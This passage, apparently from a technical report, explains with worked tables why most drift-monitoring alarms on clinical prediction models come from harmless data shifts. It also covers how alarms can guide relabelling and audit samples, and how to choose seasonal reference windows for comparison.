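None of these studies reports enough to calculate the share of alarms caused by harmful shifts. To see how the calculation works, suppose 2% of a hospital's monitoring windows contain a harmful shift, which the monitor detects 90% of the time. Another 20% contain a harmless shift, which it detects 80% of the time. In the remaining 78%, nothing has changed, and the monitor raises a false alarm 5% of the time.

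| Type of window | Windows | Chance of an alarm | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful shift | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Harmless shift | 200 | 80% | 160 |
| No shift | 780 | 5% | 39 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 217 |

Only 18 of the 217 alarms (8%) correspond to a loss of performance. With weekly windows, the hospital would get about 11 alarms a year, and about one of them would correspond to such a loss. Because real shifts usually last longer than a week, many of the alarms would come in runs, and each run would need only one investigation.

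Harmless shifts cause most of the unwanted alarms, so a stricter significance level does little to reduce them. The following table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Share of alarms that signal harm |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| No false alarms | 10% |
| Monitor detects 40% of harmless shifts instead of 80% | 13% |
| Monitor detects 10% of harmless shifts | 23% |
| Harmful shifts occur in 10% of windows instead of 2% | 32% |

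Even reducing the false-alarm rate to zero would raise the share of alarms that indicate harm by only two percentage points. Using a monitor that ignores most harmless shifts is more effective, as D3M seemed to do in the hospital records described earlier. With the other assumptions unchanged, harmful shifts would have to occur in 21% of windows for half of all alarms to indicate harm.

Even when this share is low, the alarms can help decide when to collect new labels, as Kore and colleagues suggest. If the hypothetical hospital labels 100 cases after each alarm, it needs about 1,100 labels a year, compared with 5,200 if it labels 100 cases every week. That is 78% fewer labels, but at the assumed 90% detection rate the hospital would miss a tenth of the harmful shifts. The detection rate would be much lower if many of the harmful shifts were concept shifts.

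Harmless alarms can also be useful to a hospital that already labels cases. Suppose 90% of its patients are men, so it audits 90 men and 10 women each month. If the model is wrong about 8% of men and 20% of women, the audit gives an error rate of 9.2%. If the patient mix later shifts to 90% women, the true error rate rises to 18.8%, but the same audit still gives 9.2%. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue that a shift alarm should prompt the hospital to update its audit sample.

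Field reports describe both harmless and harmful shifts. Solozobov cites a 2022 study by Eck and colleagues in which every KS test on deployed supply-chain models was highly significant, but none of the detected changes mattered in practice. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a software update for mammography machines that slightly changed the images. An unchanged breast-screening model then recalled three times as many women for further examination. The evaluation was retrospective, so it does not show how quickly a live monitor would have reacted.

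A shift that large should be easy to detect from the model's outputs. If the model normally recalls 3% of women, it would recall about 18 of 200 after the update instead of six. Without a shift, the probability of a count that high is less than one in 10,000. But as in the earlier example of the scanner and the outbreak, we can't tell the cause from the count alone. Rotalinti and colleagues also report that detected cancers rose sharply when screening resumed after the pandemic, and a good model should then recall more women.

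### Seasons and the choice of reference window

Harmless alarms also arise when the reference window comes from the wrong time of year. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* lists seasonal variation and changes in clinical protocols among the causes of shifts in medical data. The Toronto and Mayo studies do not trace any particular alarm to the season, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice.

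Suppose the share of patients with a fever follows a smooth yearly cycle, with 17% in July, 23% in January and an average of 20%, while the risk of sepsis given fever stays the same. In January, the screening model's accuracy is just under two percentage points below its yearly average, which is within the hospital's tolerance. The table shows how often a test at level 0.05 raises an alarm in January, with 1,000 patients in each window. The last column adds an unusual rise of 4.4 percentage points in the fever rate.

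| Reference window | Ordinary January | January with unusual rise |
|---|---|---|
| Last July | 92% | nearly 100% |
| The whole previous year | 37% | 97% |
| Last December | 6% | 70% |
| Last January | 5% | 62% |

Comparing January with the whole year causes fewer harmless alarms than comparing it with July, but still many, because January always differs from the yearly average. Comparing it with December works well only because the fever rate changes little around its peak. In April, when the rate is falling fastest, comparing the data with March would raise a harmless alarm about 13% of the time.

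Using the same month of the previous year as the reference gives the fewest harmless alarms in this example. But the hospital needs at least a year of data from a period when the model worked, and any other change during the year also affects the comparison. If the fever rate has risen by two points for unrelated reasons, the test raises an alarm about 18% of the time. An unusually early flu season would cause further alarms.

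Cook and colleagues set the normal range differently for different signals. For the number of times an algorithm runs, they use data from before the current calendar year, to allow for changes in the total number of scans. For scanner settings and patient characteristics, they start with the data used to develop the algorithm and may extend the range once the algorithm has performed adequately on new values. A new scanner therefore need not keep causing alarms after the team has checked the results. This is safer than using a reference window that moves forward automatically, because the new scanner's images would count as normal after a few months even if the algorithm performed poorly on them.
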